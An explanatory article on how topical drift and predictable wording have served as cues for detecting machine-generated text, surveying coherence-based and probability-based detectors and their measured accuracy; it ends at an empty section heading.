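# Topical incoherence and phrase-level fluency as signs of machine-written text, and why they weaken as models improve

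## What are the two cues, and why did language models show them?

Topical incoherence and phrase-level fluency are two cues that people have used to recognise text from a language model. A cue is a property that appears more often, or less often, in generated text than in human text. A text is topically incoherent when it doesn't stay on one subject from beginning to end. It has phrase-level fluency when its wording is grammatical and natural over a few words or a single sentence. The neural language models of the late 2010s tended to produce text with both properties, so the combination became a rough sign of machine writing. Neither property proves much alone, since people ramble too and most published prose is fluent. Newer models stay on topic far better, which has weakened the first cue.

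The pattern starts with the way these programs write. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on OpenAI's model GPT-2, used a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the words "The ferry leaves at seven each", a model might put 0.8 on "morning", 0.1 on "day", and spread the rest over everything else in the vocabulary. A program then picks one token in line with those probabilities (this step is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of all the steps:

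$$P(w_1,\dots,w_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that came next in a large body of human writing. Nothing at this stage separately scores whether a page makes sense.

A detector is a program that labels a finished text as human-written or generated, a task that Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) describe as two-way classification in their survey of the field, *Machine Generated Text*. Some detectors compute features that a researcher chose in advance, such as word frequencies or readability scores. Others are neural networks that learn the difference from labelled examples. Both kinds usually produce a score, which a threshold turns into a label.

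### Fluent sentences, wandering text

Here is an invented passage of the kind an early model might have produced:

> The ferry to the island leaves at seven each morning, and regular passengers arrive early to get a seat by the window. Many of them bring coffee from the kiosk on the quay. Coffee prices have risen sharply this year after a poor harvest in Brazil. Farmers there depend on rain in the spring, when the trees flower. Flowering trees need careful pruning, and a sharp pair of shears will last for decades. Always dry the blades before putting them away.

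Every sentence in the passage would pass in a newspaper, so phrase-level fluency is high. Local coherence, meaning how well each sentence fits its neighbours, is decent, with coffee leading to coffee prices, Brazil to its farmers, and trees to pruning. But the passage lacks global coherence, which requires the whole text to keep to one subject, story or argument. It starts by describing a ferry and ends as advice on garden tools. This movement away from the opening subject is called topical drift. Here it happens gradually, one small step per sentence, but it can also be abrupt.

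OpenAI reported the abrupt kind of topical incoherence in its own model, GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications*, the post that announced the model on 14 February 2019, presented samples that stayed coherent over a page or more. It also listed failures: repetitive text, mistakes about how the world works (such as fires burning under water), and "unnatural topic switching". The model gave reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on technical or esoteric material. A footnote said that staff had picked the published samples by hand.

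In the two-sentence prompt for the unicorn story, written by a human, a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued for nine paragraphs in the style of a science reporter, with quotations from a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and a closing remark about DNA. The story stays on topic throughout, but its details conflict. The unicorns have a "distinctive horn" and, one sentence later, four horns each. The story shows what GPT-2 could do, but because Radford and colleagues chose it as the best of ten versions, it is poor evidence of what the model usually wrote.

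The unselected samples in their paper are more useful. One set has six continuations of the same blog post about a mint chocolate cake, each 128 tokens long. Five stay with baking, but the other moves from the recipe to some odd personal rules about raw sugar and then to "this really cute card with cute little kittens". In another sample, from the smallest of the paper's four models, the biography of an American Civil War soldier breaks off and a news report from Moscow about Syria begins. The model had produced an end-of-document marker between the two, so a program could have cut the text there, but a reader who saw only the words would have seen an abrupt change of topic.

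### Why the phrases came first

Next-token training rewards correct phrasing much more often than it rewards correct structure. In the ferry passage, "blades" is an easy guess after "Always dry the" because the sentence before mentions shears, and remembering the ferry would not help. Most words in most texts can be predicted from nearby words in this way, so a model can score well on average while handling the overall subject badly.

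*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) gave the point a mathematical form. Let *I* be the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence, meaning how much everything so far reveals about everything still to come. Compare an ideal predictor that sees the entire past with the best predictor that sees only the last *ℓ* tokens. The average gap between their predictions is at most *I*/*ℓ*, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). If *I* were 100 bits, the average gap for a window of 1,000 tokens would be at most 0.1 bits per token. The bound holds because a token that badly surprises the short-window predictor carries information about the distant past, and that token is now inside the window. Only *I* bits of such information exist, so the surprises cannot go on for long.

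The theorem concerns the best possible short-window predictor, which might need an impractical amount of data to build, so it does not describe any particular network. But Sharan and colleagues drew a warning from it that fits the early models well. They argued that average error is a poor measure of how well a model captures long-range structure, because it depends so heavily on predicting common words like "a" and "the", while no short segment of a narrative carries its main message. Their example was *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film with a script by a neural network. Most of its lines of dialogue make sense individually, but the film has no plot.

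Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much of real language can be predicted from nearby words. They used three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters. At positions in news stories, Wikipedia articles, government reports, book chapters and other documents, they showed the model only the last 32 tokens, then lengthened the window until the model gave the correct next token with a clear margin over its second choice. The last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80% of cases, even in documents of several thousand tokens. This figure somewhat overstates how often a short window is enough, because it counts only tokens that the model could predict correctly and confidently, and the harder ones may well be those that depend on distant text.

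A second test in the same work suggests the same. When Vakilian and colleagues required the window to reproduce the model's whole set of next-token probabilities, not just its top choice, the window had to be longer. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) also reports that, in models built for long inputs, many tokens become more probable when the model can see distant text. The two findings are compatible, because distant text can change the probabilities without changing the top choice. Those changes matter when a model generates text by sampling from all the probabilities. A single draw can then produce a word from the wrong subject, even if that word is improbable.

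Early networks made only crude use of the context they had. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how changes to earlier text affected the predictions of an LSTM, a type of network common before GPT-2 that reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. The predictions barely changed when everything beyond roughly 200 tokens was removed, or when the words more than 50 tokens back were shuffled, but they got worse when those words were replaced with random ones. The network therefore retained roughly which distant words had appeared, but not who did what to whom. That is enough to stay roughly on topic for a while, but not to follow an argument. After a couple of hundred tokens of generated text, the model can only take its topic from what it has recently written itself.

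GPT-2 was a Transformer, a design that can use every token in its input directly, and it did better. Transformers used the particular words in distant text but made little use of their arrangement. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), replacing the distant context with other text on the same theme removed 69% of the information the model could use at long range, whereas shuffling the order of the distant sentences removed only 14%. GPT-2 still fell short of people on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. It got 63% right, with a filter that ruled out common function words, while people got more than 95%.

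The limit on input length also explains some of the incoherence, though less than it appears to. GPT-2 could read 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words of English. Once a text grew longer than that, its opening no longer influenced what came next. But the cake recipe reached the kittens within 128 tokens of a 384-token prompt, when the whole recipe was still inside the window. A larger window did not solve the problem by itself either. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) examined two models that accepted up to 8,000 tokens and found that text more than 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy.

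A person who writes about a ferry usually has some idea of what the paragraph is for, but the generation loop holds only the text so far. *Language modeling via stochastic processes* (2022) attributes the wandering of GPT-2-type models partly to this lack of a plan. *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) adds that some words need hardly any context and change nothing, while others decide the content of everything after them. In the ferry passage, "the" is the first kind of word and "coffee" turned out to be the second, but the loop picks both in the same way. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) still criticizes token-by-token generation for proceeding without commitment to a global plan. This is a fair description of the procedure, but it doesn't show how far a good network can anticipate later text within each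 step, or how much a current model drifts.

Finally, mistakes led to more mistakes. During training, a model always continues human text. During generation, it continues its own text, including any odd choice it has just made, and it has not been trained to recover from such choices. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed that it makes errors accumulate and that the usual average measure of prediction quality does not capture this. Even without such feedback, if each sentence has a 2% chance of straying off topic, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty sentences is about one in three. Feedback makes the problem worse because, after straying once, the model continues from text about the new subject.

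GPT-2's recitation of the Gettysburg Address illustrates this process. The speech appears about 40 times in the training data. When Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening and always took the most probable next token, the model recited the speech. When they sampled from the full set of probabilities, it recited for a while and then drifted, typically within 100 to 200 tokens, after which the versions diverged further from one another. The model and prompt were the same in both cases, but sampling sometimes selected less likely tokens.

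An attempt to reduce topic drift suggests that fluency and staying on topic came from separate pressures. *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective* (2020) describes a model trained with an extra reward for coherence. The model's paragraphs kept to the subject of the prompt better than those of plain GPT-2, which tended to drift, but their wording and grammar were sometimes less natural.

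### The same fluency, read in two ways

Fluent wording suggests a human author to a reader but a machine to a program. Readers take clumsy grammar as a sign of a machine. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *RoFT*, tested readers' judgment with a game in which players see a passage one sentence at a time and say when they think a machine has taken over from the human author. In a pilot with news articles, the average guess came about two sentences after the real switch, so players often mistook a sentence or two of fluent machine text for human writing. Some of their reasons concerned meaning rather than style. For example, one player doubted that a human would mention tarot cards in an obituary.

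A program can measure how predictable wording is, which readers barely notice. "The ferry leaves at seven each morning" and "The ferry smelled of oranges and diesel" are both fluent, but the second is mildly surprising. Generated text from the GPT-2 period leaned towards familiar combinations. In *Evaluating linguistic novelty in text generation using RAVEN*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared the output of four models, including GPT-2, with human text and found that its local structure, such as which word attaches to which, was substantially less novel. Predictable wording reassures readers because it sounds like what people write, but a detector can count it as evidence of a machine because people don't write that way quite so consistently. An obvious objection is that people also write predictable text, such as form letters and legal boilerplate.

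### Scoring a detector

Claims about either cue come down to counts of right and wrong labels. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 texts, of which 100 are generated (the numbers are invented):

| | Labelled generated | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly, here (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as generated, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of generated texts that it wrongly labels as human-written, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a program that labelled all of these texts as human-written would be 90% accurate without detecting any generated text.

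All of these figures depend on the threshold. A stricter one flags fewer human texts but misses more generated ones. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random generated text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three generated texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The generated text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC measures how well the scores rank texts overall, but for anyone whose own writing is under suspicion, the comparison that matters is between miss rates at a fixed false positive rate of, say, 1%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different miss rates at that level.

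## How can a program measure whether a text stays on topic?

A program cannot directly determine what a text is about, so it has to measure features that usually accompany staying on topic, such as repeated words, repeated mentions of the same people, or similar meanings in neighbouring sentences. These measures also vary with genre, length and other factors, so a detector that uses one may be picking up something other than topical drift.

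### Repeated words

Researchers tried this well before neural generators. In *Detecting Fake from Real Article* (2006), a student-sized project, Ahmed, Wang and Wu tried to separate real broadcast news from articles generated by a trigram model. A trigram model chooses each word based only on the two words before it, so it stays on topic only by chance. In *Identifying Real or Fake Articles* (2008), Badaskar, Agarwal and Arora took up the same task to build better language models. They reasoned that any property separating real news from trigram output must be one the trigram model had failed to learn.

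One candidate was what they called topical redundancy, the habit news stories have of returning to their event. The measure starts from a table *D* with a row for each word and a column for each sentence, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the sentence. Multiplying this table by its own transpose gives a second table, which compares sentences with each other:

$$A=D^{\mathsf T}D$$

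A cell of *A* is large when two sentences share many words. If we ignore function words such as "the", sentences two and three of the ferry passage share "coffee", and sentences four and five share "trees". The other 13 pairs share no words. A real report on a ferry strike would fill far more of the table, because it would keep repeating "ferry", "strike" and "union".

Badaskar and colleagues then compressed *A* by keeping only its strongest patterns (its *K* largest eigenvalues) and rebuilding the table from them. When a text keeps returning to the same words, a few patterns account for most of the table, so compression loses little. The researchers gave a classifier the mean, median, minimum and maximum of the rebuilt table. All four tended to be higher for real articles, and the median for fake articles was close to zero.

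A program using only coherence features correctly labelled 79.5% of 200 development articles, half of them fake. These features included topical redundancy and a measure of whether distant words within a sentence tend to occur together. A group of word statistics did better, at 83.0%. The two groups together reached 86.0%, and adding a grammar score raised this to 91.5%, though the full system reached only 87% on a separate test set. The comparison is a little unfair to coherence, because a fifth of the articles had only one sentence, so topic could not be compared across sentences. It also favours the word statistics, because one of them compared how well three-word and four-word models predicted the article, which works best if you already know that the fakes came from a three-word model. Even so, topic should have been an easy way to detect text from a generator that chose each word from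 only the previous two, yet the coherence features did worse.

### Repeated people and things

Sentences can share a topic without sharing a word, as when "the ferry" becomes "the vessel" and then "it". Centering theory, which Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein set out in 1995, is a linguistic theory of how this works. At any point in a text, a few entities (people, places or things) are in focus. Writers tend to make them the subject of the sentence and refer back to them with pronouns, and a text seems more coherent when successive sentences keep the same focus. In "The captain turned the ferry round. She had seen smoke", the captain stays in focus, but she would not if the second sentence were "Smoke is bad for the lungs".

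Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), made this computable with the entity grid. Each row is a sentence and each column an entity. A cell shows whether the entity is the subject (S), the object (O), present in another role (X), or absent (–) in that sentence. The table below has two columns from their example, a six-sentence news item about the Microsoft antitrust trial, and two from the ferry passage, also six sentences long.

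| Sentence | Microsoft | trial | ferry | trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | S | – |
| 2 | O | – | – | – |
| 3 | S | – | – | – |
| 4 | S | – | – | S |
| 5 | – | – | – | S |
| 6 | S | X | – | – |

A coherent text usually has a few dense columns, like the one for Microsoft, and many sparse ones. The ferry passage has no dense column. To turn a grid into numbers, the program looks at each pair of vertically adjacent cells. The full Microsoft grid has 15 entities, which gives 15 × 5 = 75 such pairs. Six of them go from subject to absent, so that transition has a probability of 6/75, or 0.08. Each cell has four possible entries, so there are 16 kinds of transition, and the program uses their 16 probabilities to describe the text.

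Barzilay and Lapata tested whether the grid could pick the original version of an article over a copy with its sentences in random order, where guessing would score 50%. It got 87.2% right on news stories about earthquakes and 90.4% on official reports of aviation accidents. But a grid model trained on the earthquake stories scored only 67.0% on the accident reports, and one trained on the accident reports scored 69.7% on the earthquake stories. These drops were surprising because the grid contains no words and good transitions ought to look alike in any text. Barzilay and Lapata explain that the transitions also reflect genre. The accident reports keep repeating "the pilot", while the earthquake stories move between "Menglian county", "the remote region" and "the site".

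The shuffling test also doesn't show whether the grid can detect a change of subject. An earthquake story with its sentences in the wrong order is still entirely about an earthquake, so a high score shows only that the grid can detect bad order. Barzilay and Lapata acknowledged that shuffled text only partly resembles the faults of machine-written text. Others applied coherence scores to detection anyway. *Automated bot Detection Based on Coherence Metric* (Marchenko and Isoieva, 2021) combined one with features of sentence structure.

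### An entity graph for neural text

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCo*, built the idea into a detector for the output of neural models. A separate program first finds the named entities in a text, and each mention becomes a point, or node, in a graph. Two different entities in the same sentence get a link, and so do two mentions of the same entity in different sentences. Writing $v_{i,a}$ for the *i*-th entity in sentence *a*, there is a link between $v_{i,a}$ and $v_{j,b}$ in two cases:

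$$\text{inner: } a=b,\ v_{i,a}\neq v_{j,b}\qquad\qquad \text{inter: } a\neq b,\ v_{i,a}=v_{j,b}$$

Suppose the first sentence of a story mentions Ortiz and Skye, the second Skye and Glasgow, and the third Ortiz again. The graph has five nodes and four links. Two links join different names within a sentence (Ortiz–Skye and Skye–Glasgow), and two join mentions of the same name across sentences (Skye–Skye and Ortiz–Ortiz). If the third sentence mentioned Brazil instead, the Brazil node would have no links.

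CoCo classifies a text using both the graph and RoBERTa, a pretrained language network that researchers often adapt into detectors. RoBERTa processes the whole text and produces a list of numbers for every entity. A second network passes this information along the graph's links, treating the two kinds of link separately, and combines the results into a representation of each sentence and then of the document. CoCo joins the document representation to RoBERTa's own summary of the text before assigning a label. Contrastive training pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart, with extra weight on the hard cases. The detector can therefore use anything in the wording that RoBERTa can use, in addition to the graph.

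Liu and colleagues tested CoCo on news from Grover (a 2019 generator of news articles), GPT-2's imitations of web pages, and two sets of news that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote from real headlines. The human articles in one GPT-3.5 set came only from *The New York Times*, while those in the other came from many outlets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of RoBERTa and CoCo with 500 training examples and with the full training sets.

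| Generator | RoBERTa, 500 | CoCo, 500 | RoBERTa, full | CoCo, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 66.2 | 69.9 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-2 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5, one newspaper | 96.7 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-3.5, many outlets | 95.7 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

CoCo scores highest in every row, but with full training data it leads by less than one point. The low-data score on Grover is also weaker than it looks, because that test set has 8,000 human articles and 4,000 generated ones, so a program that labelled everything as human would score 66.7%.

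Liu and colleagues tested versions of their detector with parts removed to see how much of the improvement came from coherence. With 1,000 Grover examples, the version without a graph or contrastive training had an accuracy of 0.770. Adding the coherence graph raised this to 0.778, and adding all the other parts raised it to 0.784. On the GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 sets, with 500 examples, the graph added 1.1 points on average. These gains are small, and chance may account for part of the graph's 0.008 gain on Grover, since repeated runs of the same detector with different random starting points typically varied by more than a point in the 500-example Grover experiment.

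The graphs themselves differ much more than that. In the Grover data, human and generated articles had almost the same average length, 463 and 456 tokens, but the human articles averaged 43.6 nodes and 107.4 links, against 32.4 nodes and 65.4 links for the generated ones. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that human text has a more complex structure of meaning. Another possible explanation is that journalists name more people and places. Each extra name in a sentence is linked to every other name there, so the number of links grows quickly even if the article is no more coherent. The share of nodes in the largest connected part of the graph, a measure that partly allows for size, was 67.3% for human articles and 64.6% for generated ones. The clustering coefficient, which reflects how tightly nodes group together, was 0.221 against 0.198. The articles do differ in coherence, but much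 less than the raw counts suggest.

Liu and colleagues were most surprised that text from GPT-3.5, the newest model, was the easiest to detect, since they had expected it to be harder than GPT-2's. They suspected their prompts were the cause, so they generated more news from keywords, summaries and outlines of real articles, and matched the lengths of the human and generated texts. RoBERTa and CoCo both still labelled over 99% of the texts correctly.

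To explain this, Liu and colleagues looked at which tokens had pushed a RoBERTa detector towards its correct answers. Single tokens differed little, with 67% helping in generated text and 64% in human text. The difference was clearer in runs of five tokens, where 14% of runs in generated text consisted entirely of helpful tokens, compared with 9% in human text. They hypothesised that a larger model fits its training data so well that it writes in general, expected phrases, which a detector can learn. Consistent with this, RoBERTa fell from over 99% on intact test articles to 64% on articles that kept only a random half of their words. So RoBERTa probably detected GPT-3.5 by its phrasing. Liu and colleagues do show one ChatGPT article that CoCo caught and RoBERTa missed, with a visibly sparser graph than its human counterpart, but it is a single case that they selected.

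CoCo did not do especially well in a later test either. Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, retrained it on texts from many generators and found that it was 86% accurate. It missed 5% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 23% of human-written ones.

### Similar neighbours

A sentence can stay on topic without naming anything that came before. "The crossing takes forty minutes" and "Bring a coat, as the deck is windy" have no entity in common, but they belong together. A program can compare their meanings by turning each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

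Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer used this method in 1998, before neural embeddings. They gave each word a list of numbers according to which other words it tends to occur with, averaged the lists over each sentence, and scored a text of *n* sentences by the average similarity of its neighbours:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}s_i,\qquad s_i=\cos(S_i,S_{i+1})$$

When Barzilay and Lapata ran this method on their shuffled articles, it scored 81.0% on the earthquake articles and 87.3% on the accident articles, a few points below the entity grid. But it needed no articles of either kind for training, so it avoids the grid's trouble with new genres.

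An average similarity between neighbouring sentences can hide a departure from the topic. The table below gives the individual similarities for three invented texts of five sentences each.

| Text | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| Steady | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.00025 |
| Repetition | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

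The first text changes subject abruptly after its third sentence, but its average is the same as that of the steady one. What differs is the transition variance, which is the average squared distance of the similarities from their mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

For the text with the jump, the differences from 0.60 are 0.20, 0.10, −0.40 and 0.10. Their squares add up to 0.22, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.055, which is 220 times that of the steady text.

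A high variance doesn't always mean that a text changes subject. The third text stays on one subject, but its variance rises because its fourth sentence restates the third. A text can also drift gradually without a high variance. The similarities between neighbouring sentences in the ferry passage could easily be as even as those in the steady text. To detect gradual drift, a program has to compare sentences that are far apart, for instance each sentence with the first.

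Park and Kim built a detector around transition variance. They compared 1,000 human and 1,000 generated texts from each of four public collections, and the generated texts had the higher average variance in all four. They attribute this to bursts of similarity, where a model restates its topic or uses a stock transition between paragraphs, rather than to topic drift, which they list among the habits of human writers. Variance alone can't confirm this explanation, since bursts and breaks in similarity both raise it. Their detector therefore also uses a signed measure, the similarity of two sentences minus the average over all pairs in the text, which is positive for a burst and negative for a break.

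The variance is a real but weak cue. Park and Kim report effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) between 0.22 and 0.38, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69. The average variances are tiny, around one millionth, so the similarities within a text typically differ by about a thousandth. These values depend heavily on the program that makes the embeddings, so a threshold set for one program can't be assumed to work for another.

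The complete detector was 97.1% accurate, with a false positive rate of 1.6%, but it also uses a RoBERTa embedding of every sentence and ten counts of style, such as hedging words, commas and first-person pronouns. The signed measure covers every link in the graph, so it may contribute more than a single variance can, but these other inputs probably account for much of the gap between 0.69 and 97%. The detector also performs worse on generators, some of them recent, whose variance is at or below the human level.

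### Trees of relations

Measuring similarity leaves out how two sentences relate. One may give the reason for another, contrast with it, or add detail. Rhetorical structure theory, which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, describes a text as a tree of such relations. In "The ferry was late because fog covered the harbour, but everyone caught the train," the clause about fog attaches to the clause about lateness as its cause, and that pair attaches to the clause about the train as a contrast. In a longer text, groups of clauses attach to each other in the same way until one tree covers the whole text. A program called a discourse parser can build the tree, with some errors.

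In *Threads of Subtlety* (2024), Kim and colleagues searched such trees for small recurring patterns, which they call discourse motifs. They found more structural variety in human texts than in generated ones, and features from the trees improved classifiers that separate the two. These features describe how an argument is structured, which is only loosely related to its topic. A parser might label every sentence in the ferry passage as an elaboration of the one before, producing an orderly tree for a text with no particular topic.

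### Sequences of topics and events

Another way to get at structure is to strip a text down to a short hidden sequence and see whether the sequence looks human. Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, did this to evaluate generators. The hidden sequence might be, for example, the section labels of a Wikipedia article. The method assumes that a writer first settles on a sequence *z* and then chooses words *x* to fit it:

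$$P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)$$

If the sequences from generated texts are distributed differently from those of real texts, the generator has failed to learn that part of the structure. Deng and colleagues examined topic, coherence in the order of the parts, and coreference (which words refer to the same person or thing). The Transformer models they tested captured topical structure but had more trouble with coherence and coreference. So by 2022 models already handled topic better than other parts of long-range structure, which weakens any detector that relies on topic drift alone.

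Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, turned the method into a detector, with events as the hidden sequence. An extraction program finds the word that signals each event. In a sentence about an executive who quit as chief of a company, that word is "quit". A whole article becomes a list of such words, perhaps "quit, replaced, announced, fell". Tian and colleagues trained a small Transformer on lists from human texts only, so that it learned which events people write about and which tend to follow which. The score of a new text is the perplexity of its list, which is high when the events are unexpected:

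$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\log P(z_1,\dots,z_m)\right)$$

If three events in a list have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product of those probabilities is 0.01 and the perplexity is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6. If all three had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

The tests covered film synopses from Wikipedia, news from *The New York Times* and the BBC, and introductions to scientific papers, with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 as the generators. Some texts came from a plain request. For others, the model first wrote an outline, and in some cases it also revised its draft. Some of the revised texts then had words replaced or sentences paraphrased. On a mixture of all these, event perplexity had an AUROC of 0.976 for films, 0.912 for news and 0.759 for papers. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works from word probabilities, scored 0.646, 0.750 and 0.734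 respectively. Tian and colleagues say the result on papers was weaker because scientific introductions don't revolve around events and extraction programs make more mistakes on them.

They also tried other hidden sequences. Nouns, their rough stand-in for topics, did badly, scoring 0.78 for films, 0.66 for papers and 0.51 for news. This agrees with Deng and colleagues. By 2024, a model's news story followed much the same sequence of subjects as a journalist's, but differed in the events it described.

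### Is structure a sturdier signal than wording?

Tian and colleagues argue, plausibly, that models will take longer to match people in high-level structure than in word choice. A detector that relies on the events in a text should also work on paraphrased text, because paraphrasing replaces the words and leaves the events in place.

On news text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC after paraphrasing was 0.53, while event perplexity's was 0.97. Asking the model to plan didn't make its text harder for event perplexity to detect either. The AUROC rose from 0.83 for plain requests to 0.95 when the model wrote an outline first, and to 0.97 when it also revised.

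For texts from plain requests, however, the word-based detector did much better than the other, at 0.99. Paraphrasing and editing also did not remove the difference in wording. Ordinary word perplexity still separated the altered news from human news almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99, but the direction of the difference reversed. With a cautious sampling setting, generated text was more predictable than human text before the changes and less predictable afterwards. A detector that relies on a fixed direction fails on a mixture of altered and unaltered text, and event perplexity succeeded largely because its direction stayed the same.

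A high score for event sequences could also come from the words in them. Tian and colleagues tested this by shuffling each list of events, which destroys the order but keeps the vocabulary. For films, the AUROC fell only from 0.976 to 0.953, and a single number summarising which event words occurred, regardless of order, reached 0.945. Generated film synopses were therefore detectable almost entirely because models chose different events from human writers, and the choice of events is close to a word statistic. For news, shuffling lowered the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.801, so the way one event led to another did carry information. For papers the drop was small, from 0.768 to 0.744.

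The shuffled news lists are the best evidence among these experiments that a detector can learn something from structure that it couldn't learn from vocabulary. CoCo's coherence graph added about a point to a detector that already used the words, and the graph may have partly measured the number of names. In Badaskar and colleagues' experiments, word statistics worked better than coherence.

Two studies from 2026 strengthen the case for simple word features. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* identifies lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is for its length) as the most influential group of features. In one experiment, a classifier using those features alone did better than one using the full set. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* describes detectors that were trained on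 ChatGPT text and then tested, without adjustment, on other subjects and generators. Detectors without hand-made features had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on human and on generated texts) of up to 99.5% on familiar material and 78 to 80% on new material. Adding hand-made features to a newer network brought the score on new material to 85.9%, and readability and vocabulary features contributed the most. These results undercut the idea that word-level features are inherently fragile. They don't show that structure is less useful than wording, though, because the features listed in *Feature-Augmented Transformers* include no measure of coherence, and its generators were mostly models from 2023 or earlier.

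Measuring structure also requires a fairly long text. Given only the first 128 tokens, about 16 events, Tian and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.83 for films, 0.84 for news and 0.55 for papers. The approach fails on single sentences. In *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) tried existing detectors on individual machine-translated sentences. None got above 62.8%, and the researchers noted that the coherence method among them was suited to paragraphs.

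The event model learned what usually happens in human-written news or film synopses, but not what distinguishes machine-written text. A human text in an unfamiliar genre could therefore get a high score for the same reason as a generated one. Genre also affected the entity grid, which lost about 20 points between earthquake stories and accident reports, all written by people.

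## How can predictable wording give a generator away?

Wording can give a generator away even when the text has no faults, because a program can add up slight preferences for certain words over hundreds of tokens. Topical drift, by contrast, is a fault, and it becomes visible only in longer text. A generator that stops drifting can still be detected by its wording unless its word choices also become more like people's.

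### Probabilities and ranks

To measure how predictable a text is, a detector runs a second language model, called the scoring model, over it. For each token, the detector records the probability the scoring model assigned to it and its rank among all possible tokens, where 1 is the most likely. The scoring model stands in for the generator because usually nobody knows which model wrote a suspicious text.

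The table shows scores for the words in "The ferry smelled of oranges and diesel", starting with "smelled". The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | Probability | Natural logarithm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| smelled | 0.001 | −6.91 | 150 |
| of | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1 |
| oranges | 0.002 | −6.21 | 60 |
| and | 0.4 | −0.92 | 1 |
| diesel | 0.005 | −5.30 | 30 |

The simplest score is the average log-probability, which here is −19.56 divided by 5, or −3.91. Perplexity, which the event-based detector calculated for lists of events, can also be calculated for words by reversing the sign of this average and taking the exponential. For this sentence it is $e^{3.91}$, or 50, as if each word had been picked from 50 equally likely options. "The ferry leaves at seven each morning" might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.8 after the same two words, which gives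 a perplexity of 10. *AuthentiGPT* (2023) sets out the usual convention, in which lower perplexity suggests machine authorship. Five words are too few to judge by, since the method relies on differences that persist over a much longer text.

Detectors often average the logarithm of the rank, so a drop from 1st place to 10th counts as much as a drop from 100th to 1,000th. The sentence about oranges averages 2.5. If the words about the timetable had ranks of 4, 1, 6, 8 and 1, they would average about 1.1. Ranks don't show how confident the scoring model was. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) also lists an entropy score, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, regardless of which word follows. Low entropy counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

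### Colouring the words

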